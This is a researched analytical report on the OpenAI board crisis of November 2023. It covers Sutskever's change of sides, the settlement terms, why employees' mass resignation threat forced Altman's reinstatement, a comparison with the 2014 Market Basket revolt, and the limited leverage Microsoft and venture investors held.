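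Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening. In one, Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". So at least one of the directors who had fired Altman was already looking for a compromise.

Later Altman asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange inspired many memes during the trial. It took place at about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, or late Sunday night in San Francisco if that time is Eastern. Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him that the board did not want him there. It was extraordinary for an interim chief executive to be telling the man the board had fired how its deliberations were going.

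The directors still had the formal authority to replace Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, and they used it. They reportedly first offered the job to Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software company GitHub, and Alex Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, but both declined. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming platform Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning.

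In the post confirming his appointment, Shear wrote that the process around Altman's removal "has been handled very badly, which has seriously damaged our trust", according to Good Morning America. He promised an investigation into the firing but said that a "specific disagreement on safety" had not caused it. Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing that they would resign. Meanwhile, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

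Replacing Murati probably did the board more harm than good. While she was interim CEO, the directors could present the firing as a change of leader within the same management team. Removing her for trying to bring Altman back gave employees who trusted her a second reason to distrust the board, and most of them had presumably never worked with her replacement.

### Sutskever changes sides

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and bring Altman back. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and threatened to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who was still on the board.

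Sutskever also apologized publicly, writing, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. At 7:45 a.m. Pacific time, less than 68 hours after the call with Altman, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported the apology and his threat to quit in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. The four directors therefore appeared united in public for at most about two-thirds of the time between the firing and the reinstatement.

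Sutskever may have had little warning of how badly things were going. According to Reuters, he testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about contingency plans such as Microsoft's. He can't have been completely cut off, since he joined the call with Anthropic and heard the executives' warning about the company's destruction. Still, he was one of the four people responsible for the decision, and he followed the reaction less closely than many of his employees did.

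Ilya Sutskever said of OpenAI in court, "I simply cared for it, and I didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Observer reports that he described his switch to supporting Altman's return as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

At the deposition, Musk's lawyer looked for a financial motive by asking whether Sutskever had worried, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity in OpenAI. Sutskever said he had not. Sutskever's lawyer then instructed him not to say what he had thought the stake was worth, so it is hard to tell how much he had at risk. His explanation is still plausible, because the threat to the company was real and he had spent eight years building it.

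He did not withdraw his accusations. When OpenAI's lawyer asked in 2025 whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the disputed safety review, he said no. At the trial he still maintained that executives who lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". He seems to have regretted how the board fired Altman, and the consequences, much more than his judgement of Altman.

### The settlement

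The talks continued under Shear. On Tuesday afternoon Bloomberg reported that he, Altman, OpenAI's investors and at least one director were discussing whether Altman should return as chief executive or possibly as a director on a transitional board. By that night they had a deal, which OpenAI announced with the caveat that the parties were still working out the details. Its main terms were:

- Altman returned as chief executive, but without a seat on the board.
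- Brockman also returned to the company without his board seat.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.
- D'Angelo stayed on it.
- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman.
- Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.
- Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his alleged conduct.

Each side gave something up. Altman had wanted every director who voted against him to go, but one stayed. He had also asked the board to absolve him of wrongdoing, but had to accept an investigation, which Taylor and Summers later hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out. The directors who had fired him let him return and gave up three of their four seats, but they kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, at least at first.

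Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, but with all four directors voting, at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had to agree as well.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the deal as proof of the directors' good faith. He argues that they genuinely wanted to keep the company because they restored Altman rather than let OpenAI dissolve. The deal is evidence that Toner and her colleagues didn't want to wreck OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have preferred in other circumstances. Almost all the staff were ready to move to Microsoft, so if the directors had held out, they would have lost the company without stopping Altman from leading the same people elsewhere. Even a director who didn't care about OpenAI as a company could have accepted the deal for that reason alone.

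On 29 November the new board took over and Murati went back to being chief technology officer. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote of Sutskever that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", and Sutskever left the following May.

The four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director on 17 November. The settlement reinstated him as chief executive within days, but he did not rejoin the board until March 2024, about four months after his removal.

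## Why could employees force a reversal?

OpenAI's employees could force a reversal because the company was worth little without them and they had a believable way to leave together. They had no vote on the board and no union. The directors gave in about a day and a half after the employees' letter threatening to quit became public on 20 November.

### The letter and its signers

The signers wanted every current director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. They also asked for new directors and suggested names. They objected to both the decision to fire Altman and the way the board did it, and wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*.

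The employees' threat to quit was slightly softer than the headlines suggested. In the letter, which Neowin printed in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers said only that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft. In another passage, which The Guardian quoted, they promised to do so "imminently" unless the board gave in, but they set no date. An employee who had not decided whether to leave could therefore sign without lying.

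The timing was tight. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* (2023) lists its report that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time and its report on the letter at 6:49 a.m. The number of signers then rose all day, which is why published totals differ:

- Early Monday: about 500, plus Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap, according to Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). The journalist Kara Swisher gave 505 out of 700, a figure that Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) repeats.
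- Later on Monday: about 600 out of roughly 770, according to Vance and colleagues.
- Monday afternoon: more than 700, a Bloomberg count that Engadget passed on. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, gave the same figure at 3:43 p.m. Pacific time.
- Monday, hour unknown: more than 730 in an updated version of WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and over 737 in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.
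- End of Monday: 747 out of 770, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Axios counted 745.

On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" signatures, probably from an older count. The best estimate is about 745, or 97% of the staff. About 25 people didn't sign, and some of them may have been on leave.

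### How the threat worked

The directors could replace a chief executive in an afternoon, and they had done so twice since Friday. They could not replace the several hundred people who knew how to train OpenAI's models and keep ChatGPT running. Much of that knowledge was in people's heads, so a new employee could not pick it up from the files in a week. One researcher wrote on X that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Guardian. (A lab whose AI systems did most of this work might depend less on its staff.)

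Employees also had a lot of money at stake. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the tender offer, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, was in its final stages. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought it would happen at a lower price. On Monday, Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that the buyers had not yet sent the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

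Best of AI's summary of interviews by Business Insider gives typical pay as a base salary starting at $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years. These figures are second-hand, but they give a rough idea of the stakes. Under the vesting terms OpenAI used in April 2023, someone two years into such a package would have vested half of the equity, or $1 million. The tender offer was a chance to turn some of that into cash, and nobody knew when the next chance would come.

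The sale gave employees a reason to threaten to leave, but also a reason not to do it. If the threat brought Altman back, they could probably still sell their units. If they quit, they would forfeit their unvested units, and their vested units would be a claim on the profits of a company with almost no staff. On money alone, most employees would do best if the threat worked and they never had to quit.

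A threat to leave only works if the other side believes it. The employees had a *credible exit*, meaning their threat was believable because they had somewhere to go. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). Many of the employees could have found a good job without either offer, but Microsoft's offer meant they could stay together and keep working for Altman.

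It also changed what staying would mean. Someone who would have stayed at a healthy OpenAI might not want to stay at one that had lost 600 people to Microsoft. Each employee who seemed likely to leave therefore gave the others another reason to leave.

### One employee's arithmetic

Signing was risky for the first few people and much safer for the rest. Sociologists describe this kind of behaviour with threshold models, in which each person joins in once a certain number of others have, called that person's threshold.

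The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has vested OpenAI units worth $1 million if the company survives and nothing if it collapses. She thinks there is a 50% chance of collapse if the board refuses to back down, and that her signature would reduce it to 49% because her colleagues respect her. Signing is therefore worth 1% of $1 million to her, or $10,000.

Employees who sign risk being fired if the board wins. The board could easily fire 50 people, but firing 700 would destroy the company it was trying to keep. If the engineer has no other job lined up, being fired would cost her $200,000 in lost pay. With an outside offer, it would cost her only $40,000, because she might dislike the new job or earn slightly less.

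| Others who have signed | Chance that the board fires her for signing | Expected cost with no outside offer | Expected cost with an outside offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| 300 | 10% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 700 | 1% | $2,000 | $400 |

She signs when the expected cost is below $10,000. Without an outside offer, she would refuse at 50 and 300 signatures and sign at 700. With an offer, she would sign at 300. If the risk falls linearly between the rows of the table, the offer lowers her threshold from about 520 signatures to 175.

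Each employee's signature counts towards her colleagues' thresholds, the number of others each of them needs to see sign first. If most employees had been waiting for about 500 others, the letter could have stalled at a few dozen names, even though nearly everyone agreed with it. An offer that lowers everyone's threshold at once can lead to 745 signatures without changing anyone's opinion.

In this example, an employee's financial stake in the company's survival explains the later signatures less well. Once 700 people have signed, one more name barely affects whether the company survives. If the engineer's signature now reduces the chance of collapse by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it is worth $100 to her. That is less than the $400 it costs her even with an outside offer, so she should leave signing to others. But if she doesn't sign and Altman returns, she will be one of about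 70 people who did not ask for him back. A 5% chance that this costs her $40,000 in lost promotions is an expected loss of $2,000, which is enough to make her sign. The last few hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first few hundred.

The employees' letter had unusually many signatures from the start, with about 500 names, including Sutskever's, in the early reports. An employee who first heard of it on Monday morning could see that the board would have to fire most of the company to punish the signers.

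Employees also had a good idea of how their colleagues felt. On Saturday night most of them publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman by posting hearts, in what SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, called "the night of a hundred hearts". Posting a heart was much less risky than threatening to resign, but employees who saw hundreds of hearts knew they would not be signing alone.

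### Why did people sign?

There is less evidence about why employees signed than about how many did. Sutskever and Murati both said under oath in the Musk trial that they had feared for the company's survival, but neither was a typical signer. For ordinary employees, the main source is interviews Business Insider conducted after Altman had won. Wccftech, Best of AI and Jeans's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* all repeat those interviews, so together they count as one source.

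The timing supports loyalty to Altman as an explanation. Employees posted heart emojis more than a day before Microsoft announced that it was hiring him, so the offer cannot have created their support. He had also said in a podcast interview earlier that year that he still approved every hire, which means many employees owed their jobs partly to him. But employees could have posted the slogan they repeated on Monday, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", out of attachment to their colleagues, without much caring who was chief executive.

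Money surely mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Jeans considers whether the revolt was as much about money as anything else and rejects the idea as too cynical. That seems right if it means money was not the only motive, but it would be strange if employees with seven-figure stakes had ignored a sale weeks from closing. Money also fits the timing about as well as loyalty does, because the sale already looked doomed on Saturday, when the hearts appeared.

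The lack of an explanation for the firing probably turned people with no strong feelings about Altman against the board. Employees who saw the board treat the chief executive this way might reasonably wonder how it would treat them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an insider account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that at one meeting the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign or watch the executive team quit. A good explanation might at least have given the directors more time.

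Concern for the mission is more complicated, because both sides appealed to it. The signers accused the directors of not caring about OpenAI's mission, while the directors thought they were protecting it. A safety researcher who fully believed in the charter could still have signed, because if nearly everyone was about to move to Microsoft, she could do more for safety there than at an OpenAI with almost no staff. So the letter isn't proof, as some commentators take it to be, that the staff had stopped believing in the charter. But it does show that very few employees were ready to support the board simply because the charter gave it final authority.

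Some people also signed under pressure, according to Business Insider's interviewees, as reported by Wccftech and Best of AI. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an interest in saying this, since it makes the revolt against her look less sincere, but the interviewees also described pressure. Neither source shows how many people felt pressured, or whether the pressure came from managers or friends.

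These motives are hard to separate because Altman's return would have satisfied all of them. The same employee could have loved working for him, wanted to sell her units, distrusted the board and not wanted to be the only person on her team who hadn't signed. Loyalty, money and anger at the board probably account for most of the first 500 signatures, while pressure and safety in numbers probably matter more for the last 200. This split is a guess based on how the count grew, since nobody appears to have surveyed the signers.

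### Nobody tested the threat

The employees never had to carry out their threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. According to Wccftech, a former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff, and most of the staff did not want to work there. Best of AI reports that Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but that some employees doubted it would.

These admissions also deserve some skepticism. After winning, employees could easily say they had never meant to leave, especially if they still worked at OpenAI and wanted to seem devoted to it. Some of the threat was certainly real, because Brockman and several others had already resigned.

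The directors had reason to take the threat seriously even if they doubted that all 745 signers would leave. If only the 150 people who understood the most important systems had left, OpenAI might have been unable to train its next model, which would have given many of the others a better reason to go. The directors could have learned how many would leave only by refusing the demand, and by then it might have been too late to get anyone back.

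Fortune concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis, and that Nadella forced the board to give in by guaranteeing every employee a job. The employees' letter was probably the largest single cause of the reversal, but The Irish Times reported that the directors were still holding out at the end of Monday, when nearly everyone who was going to sign had done so. If The Verge was right that the directors had agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, their position was already weak before anyone signed, and the letter mostly removed their hope that the staff would calm down.

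### Market Basket, 2014

Workers had restored a dismissed chief executive before, in 2014, at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with 71 stores and 25,000 non-union employees. Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain and had fought over it for decades. On 23 June that year, a board controlled by one branch fired the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other.

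Market Basket's employees took longer to organize than OpenAI's did. According to *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), headquarters staff demanded the fired chief executive's return in writing on 16 July 2014. Two days later, most of the 200 headquarters staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. Those three groups made up about 2% of the workforce, but without them the stores had no deliveries. Customers boycotted the stores and taped receipts from rival supermarkets to the windows. In less than two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90%.

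The board fought back by firing eight managers by courier, setting two deadlines for returning to work, which the protesters ignored, and holding a job fair that few people attended. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire eventually helped broker a deal, according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. On 27 August Demoulas and his side of the family agreed to buy the other branch's 50.5% of the company for $1.6 billion, and he went back to work.

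| | Market Basket, 2014 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From firing to deal | 65 days | About 4.4 days |
| From written demand to deal | 42 days | About 1.5 days |
| Workforce | 25,000 | About 770 |
| What employees did | Key staff stopped work for almost six weeks | Nearly everyone threatened to leave |
| What the deal required | A $1.6 billion purchase | A new board |

OpenAI's reversal was about 15 times faster than Market Basket's. One reason is that OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft with Sam Altman, while no rival supermarket had offered to hire Market Basket's whole workforce together with its old chief executive. The Market Basket employees who walked out went unpaid for six weeks, and three weeks into the protest an online fundraiser for the warehouse workers and drivers had raised only $93,000. They could hurt the company by staying away, but its owners would still have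 had the stores, the land and the brand. OpenAI would have lost much of what made it valuable if its researchers had moved to Microsoft.

Settling the Market Basket dispute also required a purchase. The owners wanted to be paid for their half of the company, so Demoulas had to agree a price and borrow most of the money. Nobody owned OpenAI's charity, so Altman's side had nothing to buy, and the directors could end the crisis by appointing their successors and resigning. The directors had no owners who could vote them out, but they also had none who were prepared to lose money while they held on. Market Basket's majority owners held on for two months while the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

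The smaller differences also favored the employees. OpenAI's 770 people could all reach each other online within minutes, and the share sale gave them a reason to want the matter settled before December. Sutskever also split the board by changing sides on the first day of the revolt.

The Market Basket walkout suggests that a staff revolt may not be entirely spontaneous. Demoulas says he had nothing to do with it, but in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware judge Laster (2026) found that he had led it while taking care to be able to deny it. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers would lock the doors if his relatives fired him. Altman also campaigned for his own return, but that doesn't show that he organized the letter. Even if he had encouraged it, the threat would have worked the same way, because the directors would still have faced losing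 their staff.

The judge was ruling on a second attempt to remove Demoulas, which went very differently from the first. By 2025 his three sisters, who together held a majority of the votes, had put three independent directors on the five-member board. In April the directors heard that his lieutenants were pressing employees to "choose sides", according to the law firm Goodwin's summary of the case, *There's Only One Boss* (2026). He had also approved, without telling the directors, a $15 million staff bonus tied to the 2014 boycott. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that the directors "rationally feared" he would "run the same play".

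This time the directors suspended him and his main lieutenants, the people most likely to organize a walkout, before one could begin. The suspended men visited stores to rally employees, and his spokesperson ran a campaign against the directors, but neither brought him back. Market Basket's employees had been fiercely loyal to him in 2014, and by 2025 there were more than 30,000 of them, but the majority owners supported the board and had no wish to sell. The board later dismissed him, and in April 2026 the court upheld its decisions.

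## What could Microsoft and other investors do without a vote?

By November 2023 Microsoft had paid or promised OpenAI about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. *Why Sam Altman was fired* reprints an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend. In it, Scott says Murati phoned him and Satya Nadella about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before the directors' noon call with Altman. Murati had known since late Thursday night. By Tuesday, however, Altman was texting Microsoft executives to ask which new directors they could accept.

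The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the fullest public account of the relationship, concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Under British merger law, a company with material influence can affect another company's policy, a company with de facto control can determine it, and a company with legal control has a controlling interest. De facto control is close to what this report calls effective control.

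That conclusion describes the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after Microsoft had loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing supply, so it doesn't establish how much control Microsoft had in 2023. The regulator examined the crisis separately, using both companies' internal documents, and judged that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

### A seat Microsoft never took

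The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the charity's board, but Microsoft never did. The January 2023 agreements left out this right, so Microsoft gave it up in the same month that it committed another $10 billion.

A board seat would not have let Microsoft block the firing, because four votes are a majority of seven directors as well as of six, but it could have made the firing harder to keep secret. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent, but they would then have needed the Microsoft director's signature to dismiss Altman as chief executive without a meeting. Otherwise they would have had to give 48 hours' notice of a meeting, or remove Microsoft's director too and enter an open conflict with their largest investor.

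Microsoft had a veto over some decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, describes a June 2019 internal OpenAI memo about "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval. These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors who had contributed most of the money had to agree, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

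Investors had no vote on who became chief executive. Under the 2023 agreement, they could vote only on what the regulator calls typical financial investor protections, while OpenAI GP LLC, a company wholly owned by the charity, controlled strategy and management. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board.

The veto may have mattered to the proposed merger with Anthropic, though. If the 2019 right over mergers still applied in 2023, the directors needed Microsoft's agreement to merge the capped-profit company with a rival, and Microsoft had little reason to give it. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic's side had raised practical obstacles, but not what they were. Microsoft's veto could well have been one of them, but no witness has said so.

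### Servers and unpaid money

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In principle, Microsoft could have taken ChatGPT offline within minutes.

Microsoft would probably not have done so, because it had contracted to supply the computing power and its own products relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

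Microsoft could more realistically have threatened to supply less computing power in future. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) estimated that Microsoft was on course to give OpenAI far more than the contract required. Microsoft could have redirected the surplus to its own researchers without breaking any promise. Patel and Nishball were analysts writing during the crisis, and their estimate was an inference made without the contract. But the regulator later found that Microsoft's control of computing supply let it put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, citing a strategy document that senior Microsoft managers had prepared on 25 August 2023. The options in that document remain secret, but Microsoft was evidently thinking about its control over OpenAI's computing supply twelve weeks before the firing.

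Microsoft also hadn't paid all the money. Quartz (2026) lists the total as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The day after the firing, Albergotti (2023) reported that Microsoft had wired only a small part of the $10 billion. Much of the rest was to arrive in instalments as computing purchases, so part of OpenAI's funding was access to servers. Albergotti relied on unnamed people familiar with the agreement. It was unclear whether the firing had broken any term that would have let Microsoft stop paying.

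Both threats would have taken effect slowly. A shortage of chips would have delayed OpenAI's next model by months, and a missed payment would have hurt only once the company ran low on cash, yet the directors reversed themselves in four days. They may have worried about how OpenAI would manage without Microsoft in 2024, but the published part of the regulator's decision describes no threat to cut off computing or cash that weekend.

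Microsoft could also refuse to invest more. Altman had asked Nadella for billions more dollars that autumn, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. Nadella seemed open to it at first but changed his mind after the firing. Altman was running OpenAI again by the time Nadella refused, so the refusal affected him rather than the directors who had dismissed him.

### Carrying on without OpenAI

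Microsoft could survive OpenAI's collapse because it had rights to OpenAI's technology. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights. Albergotti reported that Microsoft could keep running the existing models on its own servers if the partnership broke down. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer suggested the 2023 deal extended these rights to AGI. However, the regulator lists AGI among the exclusions, and Piedmont Exedra (2026) dates the change to 2025.

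Running a finished model is much easier than building the next one. Patel and Nishball believed Microsoft had GPT-4's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, but they did not know whether it could also freely use OpenAI's training data and code. They thought a team under Altman could continue almost where it had left off with that access, and they expected a delay of four to six months without it. A new startup would have lost more than a year, mostly because it would have struggled to get enough chips.

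On the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023), Nadella sought to reassure Microsoft's customers by saying they need not worry "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue on its own. The interview was public, so OpenAI's directors and staff could hear this too.

In the same interview he said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the remark as possible evidence of control. Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The interview transcript mostly supports him, because his next sentence was about optimizing low-level software and building tools and infrastructure. However, he was answering a question about the $13 billion, and had just said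 that the money gave Microsoft "significant rights". The remark was about more than engineering, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft could tell the board what to do.

### A new company by Saturday night

Hiring OpenAI's staff was the only threat Microsoft could carry out within days, and the company started preparing almost immediately. At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella told him to phone afterwards and added, "I have one idea."

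By 8:25 that evening Nadella had sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had prepared the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

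The American Bazaar reports from Nadella's testimony that the legal work took less than 24 hours. Smith's message reached Altman about 32 hours after the board fired him, so the lawyers either began on Saturday or finished some hours before Smith reported it.

Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman, his senior colleagues and many of the staff could cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed under oath. Most of that would have replaced the pay and equity they lost by leaving OpenAI. Divided among 770 employees, $25 billion is about $32 million each, far more than the $2 million in equity that a typical new employee reportedly received, so early employees and senior researchers must have accounted for most of the cost. The total was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, but less than 1% of Microsoft's market value of $2.75 trillion.

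Hiring the staff of its partner OpenAI would have cost Microsoft $25 billion, and Nadella testified that it "was definitely not my preferred thing". He wanted OpenAI to stay intact. That is easy to believe, because a memo Smith sent Microsoft's directors in January 2023 had projected a $92 billion return on the investment, most of which would have disappeared if OpenAI's staff left. But Nadella thought it would be even worse if they joined or founded a competitor, and he told the court, "We wanted to hang on to the band."

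He also said he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". This is harder to accept, because a board has more control over its staff when they have nowhere else to go, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. He may well have wanted to keep the staff at OpenAI, but he was helping Altman much more than the directors.

Microsoft made the offer public in two steps. Nadella announced at 11:53 p.m. on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. At 6:31 a.m. on Tuesday, Scott confirmed publicly that any OpenAI employee could join them. The employees' letter was a day old by then, so its signers had relied on private assurances.

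### What Microsoft thought had happened

Nadella said the board should have contacted him, as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", before it fired Altman. After the firing, he wanted to know whether there had been fraud, financial misconduct, or a security or ethical problem. By his account, which GeekWire reported from the trial, the directors told him nothing more specific than they had told the public. He suspected jealousy or poor communication.

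The board's silence left Microsoft to work out its own explanation. In his email, sent at 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over two issues:

- **Chips.** OpenAI's researchers and its product teams both needed graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. As ChatGPT grew, the product teams received more of them, and the researchers resented it.
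- **Jakub Pachocki's promotion.** Altman had put Pachocki, who once worked for Sutskever, in charge of the main research directions. Scott thought Sutskever had taken this very hard, especially since Pachocki was solving a problem on which he himself had made little progress.

Scott also blamed the board. He wrote that two directors from the effective altruism movement would like "an infinite bag of money" to build AGI-like systems and study them without using them. He thought none of the directors had enough experience to see that firing Altman would worsen the problems that concerned them.

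Scott's email is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed on Sunday, but much weaker evidence of why the board acted. The regulator found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, so Scott had probably heard one side of the story. He did not mention dishonesty, the main subject of Sutskever's memo. The two documents overlap on Pachocki, since Sutskever had accused Altman of making conflicting promises to him and Pachocki. Scott might have described the same quarrel without knowing about that accusation.

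If the directors had explained themselves on Friday, Nadella might still have backed Altman. But he might have moved more slowly if he had thought he could be hiring someone who had misled OpenAI's board about safety reviews.

### "Strong strong no"

Microsoft's most direct attempt to shape the new board came on Tuesday 21 November, in a text thread between Altman, Nadella, Scott and later Smith. Altman was negotiating his return and wanted to know which directors Microsoft would accept. Nadella replied "No" when Altman asked about one candidate.

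The court first released the messages with most of the names blacked out. A version introduced at the trial restored many of them, and GeekWire identified Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, as the person Scott had answered with a "strong, strong no." Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, until Nadella pointed out his connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

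| Candidate | What Microsoft's executives said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Nadella and Scott opposed her | She did not join |
| Bing Gordon | Scott suggested him, Nadella objected | He did not join |
| Larry Summers | Smith called him "too risky" | He joined that month |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | She joined in March 2024 |
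| Leslie Kilgore, a former Netflix executive | Smith and Scott praised her | She did not join |

Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people for the board, and none of them got a seat in the settlement. Nadella was asked at the trial what Microsoft could do if its suggestions were ignored, and he answered, "None," The American Bazaar reported. Scott offered in a message to quit for six months and take a seat himself. Nadella gave the message a thumbs down, and Scott said the offer was not really serious.

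Microsoft failed to get its own candidates onto the first board or to keep Summers off it. The thread therefore doesn't support a claim as strong as that of Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, who argued that a giant company had in effect chosen the directors of a charity. Altman told the group that the proposed arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella responded by asking for Summers' phone number.

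Microsoft may have had more power to keep people off the board than to choose its members. This is uncertain, because Greene was the only person whom Altman's side seems to have considered and Microsoft then kept off. (Gordon was Scott's own idea.) The old directors, who made the appointments, might have rejected Greene anyway. The regulator concluded that Microsoft had been consulted indirectly, through Altman, and that its role "was not decisive".

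Still, it is remarkable that Altman, whom a charity's board had just fired, was asking a company with billions at stake who should supervise him. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions, which is probably true. If so, it suggests that Altman thought Microsoft's approval was worth having even though nobody legally needed it.

The executives also had their own idea of a good director. When asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted people mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That was a reasonable goal for an investor after such a weekend, but the job of the charity's directors was to put its mission ahead of the investment.

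### Investors with even less power

The venture capital firms had less leverage than Microsoft. They included Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and a16z, according to *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). Most had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion and gave them a share of future profits but no control. At the $86 billion valuation in the pending sale, their holdings would have roughly tripled on paper in seven months.

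These firms lobbied all weekend for Altman's return to OpenAI. Microsoft wanted that too, but it was the only investor with a tolerable alternative, which was to hire Altman itself. Its decision to do so made the other investors' position worse, because Microsoft could carry on with OpenAI's people and technology while they might be left with a stake in a company without staff.

By Monday some of the firms were talking to lawyers. *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Reuters, 2023) quotes two law professors on why this was not much of a threat. Minor Myers, of the University of Connecticut, said that nobody was quite "in the seat of an injured investor", because the directors owed their duties to the charity. Paul Weitzel, of the University of Nebraska, thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, since the law gives boards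 wide latitude to make decisions that turn out badly. OpenAI's use of a limited liability company could have protected the directors further.

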